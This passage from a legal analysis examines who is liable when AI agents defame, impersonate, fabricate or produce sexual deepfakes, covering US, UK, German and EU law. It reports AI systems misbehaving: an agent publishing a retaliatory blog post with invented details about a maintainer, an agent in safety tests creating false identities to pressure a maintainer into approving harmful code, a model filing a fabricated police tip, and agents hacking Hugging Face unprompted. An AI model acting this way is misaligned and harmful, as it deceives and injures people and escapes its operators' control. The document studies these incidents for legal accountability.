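Before anyone complains, a company may know that some of its outputs are false without knowing which. The security expert Schneier (2026) calculates in *AI and Liability* that AI Overviews could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on a 10% error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. The figure is too high if some searches produce no overview, but no staff could check even a small fraction of that number. Once a letter identifies a false accusation against a named person, the company will find it much harder to plead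 ignorance of it.

Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came on 14 August. Adams considered it possible that the responsible staff read about the same accusations, could have stopped them and did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice. Neither side gave the court the letters, so the court does not know which accusations the letters mentioned.

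The contents of earlier complaints matter because a model can make a new false claim about the same person each time. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the case of James Keene, a former FBI operative who says he complained to Google in May 2025 after its AI stated that he was serving a life sentence. According to his lawsuit, Google apologised privately, but an overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026, and another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" that September. If Keene proves this, the repeated life sentence is good evidence that Google ignored a known falsehood. The drug claim is a different accusation, so the earlier complaints are weaker evidence about it.

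A federal judge in Illinois allowed part of Keene's case to proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. In this case he counts as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on a particular subject, so he too must prove actual malice. Google has argued that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from reading the overviews as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Disclaimers may affect what readers believe, but they have no bearing on whether Google's staff knew a particular claim was false.

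Receiving a complaint does not by itself prove that a company is at fault. People also complain about accurate reports of their crimes, so the company is entitled to some time to investigate, but after that, doing nothing becomes harder to defend.

### The German ruling on Google's own statements

In Germany, a claimant who only wants a false statement stopped does not have to prove fault. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted a temporary injunction over Google's AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams. The overview cited a law firm's warning notice that concerned a different company (UTS, 2026). The disputed claims included that the publishers lured customers into "subscription traps" and demanded payment from people who had already paid (judgment translated in PPC Land, 2026). The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct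 the information, according to ASIS International.

German courts have long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly liable for the content of other people's websites. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a Munich court instead held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews. The court classed the overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the EU's protections for hosts and search engines (LG München I, 2026). The court also rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

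The decision shows how a court can hold a company responsible for a machine's statements without finding anyone who knew they were false. It is less useful to an American claimant seeking damages, who must still prove fault. Google also built the tool, ran it and displayed the result, whereas an agent's developer and operator are often different parties.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Volokh has counted at least nine American lawsuits over alleged AI libel, and Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* covers the latest two. The cases against OpenAI and Google concern answers or search summaries. Nobody appears to have sued over a defamatory post that an agent published unasked.

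The closest published discussion may be a thought experiment in Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021). An artificial companion hears its owner complain about a coworker, then logs in to Twitter for the owner and posts vicious lies about that person. The coworker might sue the owner, who might blame the manufacturer, and experts could disagree about whether the behaviour came from the agent's design or its experience with the owner. The MJ Rathbun case is similar, except that the agent's operator is not known to have complained about Shambaugh.

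OpenAI won in *Walters* partly because the only relevant reader of the output was a journalist who had seen warnings. A public blog can reach thousands of people who have never used the model or agreed to its terms. Unless the blog carries a prominent warning, a court is more likely to find that a reasonable reader could have believed it.

A chatbot usually makes false claims about people a user has asked about, but an agent can pick its own target. The victim may then have no chance to complain before the agent posts. That makes it much harder, at least for the first post, to prove actual malice by showing that the defendant had been told the claim was false.

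Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of the operator who deploys it, so that the operator is liable for its errors just as a company is liable for errors by the writers it hires. This is a sensible way to identify a defendant, but the comparison is incomplete because an employer normally answers for an employee's own wrong, and software can't commit one. Without a new rule, the claimant would need to show that the operator was personally at fault.

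### Could Section 230 protect anyone?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the main American protection for companies that host other people's content. It prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

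**The platform** has the strongest protection. A website that only hosts an agent's blog did not help to write it, and under *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a host generally keeps its immunity even after being told that a post is defamatory. Being notified of a falsehood can therefore weaken the defence of the company that generated it, but generally not that of the company that hosts it.

**The developer** has a much weaker argument, because its model composed the words. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring Volokh, holds that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Henderson and colleagues argue more cautiously that the answer depends on technical details. For example, a system that only quotes existing web pages looks more like a search engine than one that writes new sentences does. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments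 for dismissing Starbuck's claim, perhaps because it expected little from that defence.

**The operator** could point out that the law protects users as well as providers, and argue that the developer's model supplied the post. The developer could reply that the operator's instructions produced it. These arguments should not let both escape liability, because more than one party can be partly responsible for the same content. An operator who wrote a combative personality file contributed more to an attack than one who only asked for bug fixes. A court might well refuse to protect even the second operator, who set up the agent and gave it somewhere to publish, though the operator's argument could still succeed.

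### Applying the elements to the post about Shambaugh

No court has considered MJ Rathbun's post, so this section applies general principles of American law to the published facts. State law could change parts of the analysis.

Much of the post was probably opinion. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and attributed his rejection of the code to ego, insecurity and fear of competition. A court would probably treat guesses about a person's motives as opinion, especially if readers could see the rejected code and judge for themselves. Shambaugh had also turned the code down because the task was meant for human contributors, so calling that discrimination is a harsh description of something that did happen.

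The invented details are more promising for a claimant. Shambaugh wrote that the post presented hallucinated details as truth. To support a claim, a detail would need to be checkable, false and damaging to his reputation. A wrong date would not be enough, but a made-up incident in which he mistreated another contributor could be.

Shambaugh was probably a private individual, not a public figure, when the post appeared. He helps to maintain widely used software, but few people outside that community would have known his name. Closing a code submission is routine work for a maintainer, so a defendant would have only a weak argument that enforcing a policy in public made him a public figure on the narrower subject of AI contributions to open-source projects. The publicity that followed does not help the defendant either, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that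 defendants cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure. Shambaugh has since written and spoken publicly about the affair, so he could count as a public figure in a claim over a new post about him and AI agents.

**Who published it?** The agent put the post online, but only a person or company can be a defendant, and the operator is the best candidate. Under American law, publication can generally be negligent as well as deliberate, so even if the operator denies having ordered or read the post, that would not settle whether they published it. Someone who gives a program a public blog, tells it to write about its dealings with named people and reads nothing beforehand could count as having published the result.

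The developers are less likely to be publishers. In *Walters*, OpenAI's product delivered the false statement directly to a reader, whereas here a model returned text to software that the operator controlled, and that software posted it.

If Shambaugh is a private individual, he would need to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care to ensure that what the agent published was true. The operator's failure to review posts that named people is good evidence of negligence. To succeed against a developer, he would need evidence that a reasonable company would have prevented this kind of accusation, and none has been published.

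If a court did consider Shambaugh a public figure, the operator's inattention would become a defence, because a person who never read the post could not have doubted its truth. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as actual malice, but the published evidence about this operator is not enough to establish either that or wilful blindness.

The operator's six days of inaction after learning of the attack may also matter. A chatbot makes a new statement each time it answers, but leaving a post online does not normally count as publishing it again. Even so, a person can sometimes become responsible for someone else's defamatory words by refusing to remove them from property they control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court allowed a claim against tavern owners after a bartender failed to promptly remove a defamatory message about a woman from the men's room wall. The operator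 could be in a similar position if they knew what the post claimed and could delete it.

Harm may be the weakest part of the claim. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, which suggests that some readers believed its post. But he was a volunteer, and he is not publicly known to have lost a job or contract. A dispute about AI in open-source software is probably a matter of public concern, in which case he would have to prove actual harm unless he could prove actual malice. Distress and damage to his reputation could count as harm, but the award might be small.

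On these facts, Shambaugh's best claim would be negligence against the operator, limited to the false factual details he could identify. He would first need the operator's name. Many American courts require a claimant to produce some evidence before they unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court required enough evidence to survive a request for judgment without trial, but excused a public figure from proving actual malice at that stage because it is hard to show what an unidentified person was thinking.

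## Sexual images and impersonation: what must be proved

An operator who never read an agent's post may still lose a defamation case for being careless. Laws on sexual images and impersonation more often require that somebody acted "knowingly" or "intentionally". The outcome then depends on exactly what that person had to know or intend. For example, a law might require them to know that an image existed, but only to have been careless about whether the person shown had consented.

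### Publishing an image nobody knew about

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" certain sexual images of identifiable people online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The Act became law on 19 May 2025. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* on Eric Goldman's blog, its criminal provisions took effect immediately.

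For a forgery of an adult, the prosecution must prove that the person depicted did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. It must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

No well-known case involves an agent with a broad goal making a sexual image of a real person without being asked, so the example here is invented. An operator tells an agent to get a singer's fan account to 100,000 followers, gives it an image generator and leaves it running overnight. The agent finds that revealing pictures get the most shares, and it posts a convincing fake nude of the singer.

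The prosecution should have little trouble with the harm requirement, because actual damage to the singer is enough even if nobody intended it. The obstacle is "knowingly", which the Act doesn't define. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read the same word in a child pornography statute to require that the defendant know the material was sexual and a performer was under age. By the same reasoning, the operator would have to know that the agent was posting a sexual image of a real person, but the operator was asleep and didn't know. Wilful blindness might substitute for that knowledge if the agent had posted such pictures before and the operator, believing more were coming, had switched off the notifications.

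It is less clear whether the operator must also know that the singer did not consent. For real photographs of adults, the U.S. Congress applied the phrase "knew or reasonably should have known" to the depicted person's expectation of privacy, but the provision on forgeries has no equivalent. This may not matter much in practice, since few people who knew about the picture could believe the singer had agreed to it.

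The requirements are stricter for images of minors. The publisher must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, and actual harm cannot replace that intent. If nobody knew about the image, nobody had that intent. Other federal laws on sexual images of children apply separately. The Act also punishes anyone who "intentionally threatens" to publish a forgery for purposes such as coercion. An agent could make such a threat against someone obstructing it, but an operator who did not know about the threat would not be guilty of this offence.

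A developer is no easier to convict, because the prosecution would have to prove that it knowingly published the picture its model generated. General awareness that the model can produce nude images would not be enough. The Act extends an existing defence for people who merely provide access to a network, but that defence does not cover creating the content, so it offers the developer little.

### Getting the image removed

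The singer can have the picture removed without proving what anyone knew. A platform that mainly hosts its users' content must take down a non-consensual sexual image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual. Platforms had a year to set up this process, and the deadline passed in May 2026.

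The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. To obtain a civil fine, it generally has to show that the platform knew its conduct broke the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew. A platform that ignored a valid request would struggle to deny knowing.

The duty has gaps that matter more for agents than for people. A platform must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", but an agent can generate a slightly different picture every hour, and each may need a new request. The duty doesn't cover email, and it probably doesn't cover a website that the operator runs and fills only with the agent's posts, because that site doesn't mainly host content from users. The operator may then be the only person who can take the picture down, and this part of the Act doesn't require them to.

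### Creating and requesting images in other countries

In England and Wales, creating a fake intimate image can be an offence even if nobody publishes it. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended in 2025, a person who "intentionally creates" such an image of an adult commits an offence if the adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. Sharing an intimate image and requesting a fake one are separate offences.

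The part about consent is easy to prove against the operator of the fan account, because someone who never thought about the singer's consent had no belief about it, reasonable or otherwise. But the operator did not intentionally create the picture. Even the wider meaning of intention in English law, which includes results a person recognises as virtually certain, doesn't cover an image the operator never expected.

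The request offence looks more promising because a request can be in general terms. An operator who writes "post the sexiest pictures of her you can make" has probably requested an intimate image, even without describing a particular one. The instruction to reach 100,000 followers is not such a request, even if it was easy to foresee that an agent might try making an intimate image. The offence therefore covers some images that an instruction only implied, but not images that an agent produced on its own initiative.

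Australia's federal offence is similar. The prosecution must prove that a person intentionally transmitted the sexual material, but only that they were reckless about whether the person shown consented. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to intentionally produce and publish sexual deepfakes when this is likely to cause serious harm.

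Legislators seem to have had in mind a defendant who made or shared the picture and then claims to have thought the victim agreed. English and Australian law make that defence difficult, because on consent the prosecution need only prove that the defendant was unreasonable or reckless. The operator of an AI agent has a different defence, that they did not know the picture existed, and making fault about consent easier to prove does not defeat it.

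### What the Grok user selected

In August 2025, several news outlets reported that xAI's video tool, Grok Imagine, had made nude videos of Taylor Swift without being asked. Firstpost wrote that it did this "even without being prompted for sexual content". The reporter whose test started the story had typed nothing sexual, but had selected the tool's "spicy" setting.

The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes how a reporter asked Grok for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. The reporter picked one of her in a skirt and halter top, tapped the button to make a video and chose the "spicy" preset over "custom", "normal" and "fun". After the reporter confirmed a birth year, the tool produced a video of Swift tearing off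 her clothes and dancing in a thong.

The user had therefore asked for something suggestive, though not explicitly for nudity. The setting did not always produce nudity, and in some of The Verge's other tests the videos showed Swift only swaying or gesturing at her clothes. A first-time user could reasonably say they expected a mildly suggestive clip. If the English offence applied, a user who had watched the tool undress several people and then selected "spicy" again would find it much harder to deny making a general request for a nude image.

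The American Act fits the episode less well. The tool delivered the video to the person who had requested it, and a court might not call that publishing. The Verge found the likeness recognisable but slightly off. If a reasonable viewer could tell that the video was fake, it wouldn't count as a digital forgery. A user who posted a more convincing version would have published it knowingly, even if they had not expected nudity when they pressed the button.

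The reports are better evidence about the developer than about the user. When the reporter asked for nude pictures in words, the tool returned blank squares. It also refused to animate pictures of children inappropriately. So xAI could restrict sexual content, but its video preset undressed a real adult. The company's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of people, but the product didn't enforce it, so the policy is weak evidence of care. Firstpost reported that Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has worked on legislation against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that the result was misogyny "by design".

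McGlynn's criticism is persuasive as a judgement about the product, since somebody chose to offer a "spicy" preset for pictures of real people. A criminal court would need to know more, including who had tested the preset on celebrities and what they had seen. After August 2025, the company could hardly claim it didn't know what the preset could do.

The user chose each step in Grok Imagine, so it isn't an agent. But its preset resembles an agent's personality file, because a vague word chosen in advance can shape the output more than the request typed later. In the much larger Grok scandal of January 2026, users on X mostly typed what they wanted, such as for a woman in a photo to be shown in a bikini, so there was less doubt about who had asked.

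### Posing as someone real

An agent can deceive people about its identity by posing as a real person, inventing a person or hiding that it is a machine. Most of the law on this concerns posing as real people or organisations.

A California statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without consent credibly impersonates another actual person" online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get its code accepted, and the agent signs a favourable review with a respected programmer's name. The programmer is real and the signature is convincing, but an operator who never saw the review did not know about the impersonation and had none of the required purposes.

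The federal crime of aggravated identity theft also requires the defendant to know that the identification belongs to a real person. The Supreme Court held this in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), where a man had given his employer false identity documents with numbers that belonged to other people. An agent might invent a name and number that happen to belong to someone. Even an operator who had approved the false identity might not be guilty of this offence if they thought it was fictional.

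Many statutes on impersonating officials require an intent to make someone obey. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Perjury and Falsification in Official Matters*, a person commits an offence by falsely claiming a public position "with intent to induce another to submit to such pretended official authority" or otherwise rely on it to their detriment. If an agent chasing unpaid bills signs its emails as a city tax inspector, it has written the sort of message the offence covers, but its operator can still deny having that intent.

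The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in 2024, is more useful in that case. It prohibits anyone from "materially and falsely" posing as a government body or business in commerce and requires no particular state of mind. The FTC could therefore act against a company whose agent sent the tax emails, even if no employee knew about them. A civil fine would still require actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. In 2024 the FTC also proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals.

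### Inventing a person

Making up a person is not generally a crime, but it usually becomes one when somebody uses the invented person to obtain something or to mislead an authority.

The most serious documented example is the agent in AISI's tests that created false identities to press a maintainer into approving harmful code. According to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI had never seen deception "of this severity that was targeted at a real person, unprompted". Fraud law fits this case poorly. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a representation they know is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend by doing so to gain money or other property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. The agent was trying to get a code change approved, which isn't obviously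 property. American wire fraud law likewise requires a scheme to obtain money or property.

Even if a court accepted that the approval had financial value, it would still have to find that a person had acted dishonestly. AISI's staff did not write the messages and learned of them only after they were sent. Hacking laws may fit the harmful code better than fraud law fits the invented people, but they too generally require intent or knowledge.

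Fraud law would be more useful against an operator who wanted sales. An agent told to sell a diet product might post reviews from 50 satisfied customers it invented. If the operator reads the reviews, knows the customers don't exist and keeps taking orders, a prosecutor can point to both knowledge and an intention to gain. The first reviews are harder to prosecute, since they may have gone online before anyone saw them.

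### Hiding that the sender is a machine

California's 2018 bot law has one of the most demanding mental requirements of any law discussed here. It applies to someone who uses a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, and with the aim of encouraging a sale or influencing a vote. The law was a response to deliberate commercial and political deception. It would not apply to an agent that posed as a human to get its code accepted, even if the operator planned this, unless a sale or an election was involved.

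Other legislators have avoided the question of intent. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A provider can break this rule through poor design. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which for many agents is the maker of the agent software rather than the model's developer. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, a business accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws cannot use as a defence the fact that a generative AI made the unlawful statement.

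### Who "knowingly" lied to the Philadelphia police?

The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved an invented witness and did not disclose that it came from an AI. The department objected to both, complaining of fabricated information presented "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). No equivalent of California's bot law covers messages to the police, so any prosecution would depend on the false information.

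The more serious of Pennsylvania's two false-report offences covers knowingly lying to a police officer "with intent to implicate another". The tip didn't name or describe anyone, so it could hardly have implicated anybody, and no investigator received it.

The lesser offence fits much better. It applies to someone who "pretends to furnish such authorities with information" about an offence when "he knows he has no information" about it. A prosecutor would have to prove each of these elements.

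**A person acted.** The agent filled in the form, but it cannot be a defendant. Anthropic and any employee who was personally at fault can be.

**Somebody pretended to have information about an offence.** The agent falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene of a murder. The murder was real, so the agent did not report an imaginary crime. ABC News reported that the tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," but the sighting was invented despite the word "may".

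**The information went to the authorities.** The spam filter is less of an obstacle to proving this offence than the more serious one, which requires an officer to receive the information. The police later found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so it had reached the department's system.

**The person knew they had no information.** If asked, everyone who worked on the test would presumably have said they knew nothing about the murder, which literally satisfies the word "knows". But no employee is known to have been aware that anything was going to the police, so it is hard to say that any of them *pretended* to have information.

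A prosecutor could argue, though the argument is strained, that an employee who let an agent submit invented entries to random websites had pretended recklessly. The offence does not specify a state of mind for pretending, and Pennsylvania's criminal code follows the *Model Penal Code* in requiring at least recklessness when a statute is silent. But pretending is normally deliberate. The prosecutor would also have to find someone who was aware that false information might reach the police, and nobody has published evidence of that.

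Other Pennsylvania offences raise the same difficulty. Unsworn falsification requires a written statement that the writer doesn't believe and an "intent to mislead a public servant". According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to have "only been producing example content". If so, even a human who did the same might lack that intent. Tampering with public records is broader because it covers anyone who "knowingly makes a false entry" in a record that the government receives or keeps, whether or not they meant to mislead. A tip in police records could be such an entry, but the employees did not knowingly make it.

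The agent submitted the tip in July and Anthropic discovered it in September, so the discovery doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The false-report offences don't punish a failure to correct an earlier report. Under Pennsylvania law, a timely retraction can be a defence to perjury and unsworn falsification, which gives some people a reason to admit a false statement quickly. It isn't clear how that defence would apply to an online form with no formal proceeding.

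On the published evidence, nobody knowingly gave the police false information. That could be different if an employee had watched the agent draft the tip, understood what the form was for and let the submission go ahead. The prosecution would then have a person who knew the information was invented and chose to let it reach the police, but it might still have to argue about whether letting the agent continue was an act or only an omission.

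### The required state of mind for each law

An agent cannot commit any of these offences. The "agent" column shows whether its behaviour could match the required state of mind if a court applied the offence's wording to a machine. The other two columns assume that neither the operator nor the developer ordered the content or saw it beforehand.

| Law | Required state of mind | Agent | Operator | Developer |
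|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, fake image of an adult | Knowing publication; actual harm can replace intent to harm | Possibly, if it recognised the image as sexual and the person as real | No, unless wilfully blind | No, unless wilfully blind |
| English offence of creating a fake intimate image | Intentional creation, without a reasonable belief in consent | Possibly | No | Very unlikely; a product designed to make such images would be the best evidence |
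| English offence of requesting one | Intentional request, which can be general | Possibly, if it asked another system for the image | Only if the instructions implied such an image | Unlikely, since it receives requests |
| Australian offence of transmitting sexual deepfakes | Intentional transmission; recklessness about consent is enough | Possibly | No | No |
| Californian online impersonation | Knowledge, and a purpose such as harming or defrauding someone | Possibly, if the deception was a means to its goal | No | No |
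| UK fraud by false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be misleading, and intent to gain or cause loss | Uncertain, because dishonesty is hard to apply to a machine | No, until they learn of the deception and continue | No |
| FTC impersonation rule | None for a violation; actual or fairly implied knowledge for a civil fine | Not needed | Yes for a violation, if the agent was acting in commerce | Unlikely, unless it also ran the agent |
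| Californian bot law | Intent to mislead about being artificial, in order to deceive for a sale or vote | Possibly | No | No |
| EU duty to disclose AI | None stated for the duty | Not needed | Only if it is also the provider | Yes, if it is the provider |
| Pennsylvania's fictitious-report offence | Knowledge of having no information, and a pretence of having some | Possibly | Very unlikely; it would depend on the argument about reckless pretence | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

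## Holding someone liable when nobody had the intent

If an agent invents a sighting and reports it to homicide detectives without any person knowing, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge, even though a person who did the same could be charged. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

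The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that when machines learn as they operate, it would be unfair to blame their makers or users for behaviour that neither could predict or control.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the liability gap is narrower than Weil's warning suggests. Under existing libel rules, Shambaugh could probably sue the operator for carelessness without proving that anyone wanted to hurt him. There is still a gap if the operator was careful, the victim is a public figure, or the relevant law requires intent or knowledge.

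### What the hacking statute requires

In the most prominent example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, during a security test in July 2026, although no human at OpenAI had told them to. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in.

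The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act as it stands for these incidents.

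Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer whom Johnson also interviewed, thinks only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they were capable of it. That is a good argument that later companies were reckless, but a weaker one that they knew about any particular break-in.

Civil courts may test the point sooner. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

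### Objective standards of care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two rules for assigning liability without having to find a state of mind that doesn't exist. First, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Second, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to show reasonable care instead.

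Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law's reason for requiring proof of a speaker's state of mind does not apply to a program. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. The Court feared that people would otherwise censor their own lawful speech. A program has no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software.

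But the program's operator can be deterred from speaking. Someone who uses an agent to publish political commentary might stop if one careless falsehood about a senator could lead to a large damages award. Ayres and Balkin partly address this by keeping the ordinary libel rules for a person who writes a prompt and then chooses to publish the result, but this doesn't cover a commentator who lets the agent publish without reading its output first. The loss to public debate seems tolerable in a case like MJ Rathbun's, because the operator is not known to have held any opinion about Shambaugh that the law could have discouraged them from expressing.

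The presumption of intent is harder to defend. Ayres and Balkin support it with a rule from American tort law about people who know that a consequence is certain or substantially certain, but "foreseeable" covers far more consequences. A hostile blog post was foreseeable when MJ Rathbun went online, though far from certain.

In the MJ Rathbun case, this approach would change little if Shambaugh is a private individual, since negligence is already enough for liability in most states. It would matter much more if he were a public figure, because the operator could no longer win by pointing out that they never read the post. However, the actual malice rule comes from the Constitution, so legislators can't remove it by statute, and courts would have to accept that it doesn't protect what an agent writes.

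Shambaugh could also try suing the developers. Ayres and Balkin compare a model that invents accusations to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. On their view, its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep updating the system, and a warning label would not excuse a bad design. Shambaugh would still need to show that a reasonable design would have prevented the post.

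Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks even less needs to change. In Herbosch's view, AI mostly resembles traditional products, and courts have solved its supposedly new problems before. For example, it can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but so can proving that a doctor's mistake, and not the illness, harmed a patient. Herbosch would make targeted changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

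Under any standard of care, a victim goes uncompensated if the defendant was careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator had reviewed every post that named a person, and the agent had put its attack in a code comment instead. The operator would have a good defence, and Shambaugh would bear the loss.

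### Treating the operator like an employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the employee well. The usual justification is that whoever profits from the work should also pay for the damage it predictably causes.

Ohm gave senators an intuitive reason to extend this to agents. According to Johnson, Ohm said the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

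Software can't commit a legal wrong that its operator could be liable for, but a legislature could tell courts to judge the agent's conduct as they would judge a human's in the same job. A reasonable writer does not publish invented details about a named volunteer. By that standard, MJ Rathbun's conduct fell short, and the operator would be liable to Shambaugh for any false and damaging detail, however careful the operator had been.

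An employer is not usually liable for what an employee does on a "frolic of their own", meaning outside the job. MJ Rathbun's operator would have trouble using that exception because they told the agent to blog about its dealings with maintainers. The operator would have a stronger argument if they had told the agent only to fix bugs and it had started a blog by itself. Even an express ban might not protect the operator, because employees can be acting within their jobs while disobeying instructions.

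Employer-style liability also doesn't remove the need to prove a state of mind where the law requires one. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court held a newspaper liable for a reporter's knowing falsehoods about a family, whether or not the publisher knew of them. If Shambaugh were a public figure, his claim would fail unless a court found something equivalent to the reporter's knowledge in the agent, perhaps with the counterfactual tests that researchers have tried on language models.

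It is also unclear who the employer is. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that both the developer and the user shape a model's behaviour, and that few precedents help to choose between them. The operator looks more like an employer than the developer does, because the operator assigns the work and can end it at any time. But an operator who is a hobbyist may lack the money or insurance that employers usually have.

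### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the defendant would pay if Shambaugh showed that the agent caused the harm. He would not have to compare the agent with anybody. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, argues for strict liability on practical grounds. Victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about how the model was designed and trained. Developers also use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller businesses that are less able to test or fix the model.

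Strict liability would also weaken developers' incentive to avoid safety tests that might produce evidence against them. A reader commenting on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online proposal for a different reform, considered this a big advantage while there are no good standards for careful behaviour. A developer would have to pay for the harm whether or not it had tested for the fault, so it would have good reason to find the fault first.

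Critics usually object that a company must pay even if it did everything it reasonably could, and may withdraw a useful product as a result. Supporters respond by limiting the rule to the worst harms. Liu reports that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider it when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute would apply it only when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm.

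Those limits make strict liability easier to defend, but they also exclude the MJ Rathbun case, because a damaged reputation is not an injury of that kind. Congress or a state could write a broader law, but under *Gertz* it could not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. The post about Shambaugh probably concerned such a matter, so strict liability is among the remedies least likely to help him.

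### Judging the agent's intent and charging the company

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests that whoever deploys a model should be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. If the law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The proposal covers crimes as well as civil claims.

The main attraction of this approach is that legislators wouldn't have to rewrite every offence. Fraud would still require deception for gain, and false reporting would still require a pretence. Only where the court looks for the state of mind would change. A company that wanted to avoid conviction would have a strong reason to study what its models aim at and change it.

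The proposal would produce a strange result in the MJ Rathbun case. It defines the deployer as whoever runs the model, so Anthropic would be liable for Claude even on Google's hardware, and a private individual would be liable for a model they ran themselves. MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies. If those companies ran the models themselves, as they normally do with their best-known ones, the company whose model wrote the attack would be liable, and the operator who set the goal and read nothing would not. Outsiders don't know which company that was. The rule would work better here if it treated the operator as the deployer.

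A court would then have to decide whether the damage to Shambaugh's reputation was a means to the agent's goal or only a side effect. If it was a means, the deployer would be liable for an intentional wrong. But nobody can run the tests needed to decide this without the full record.

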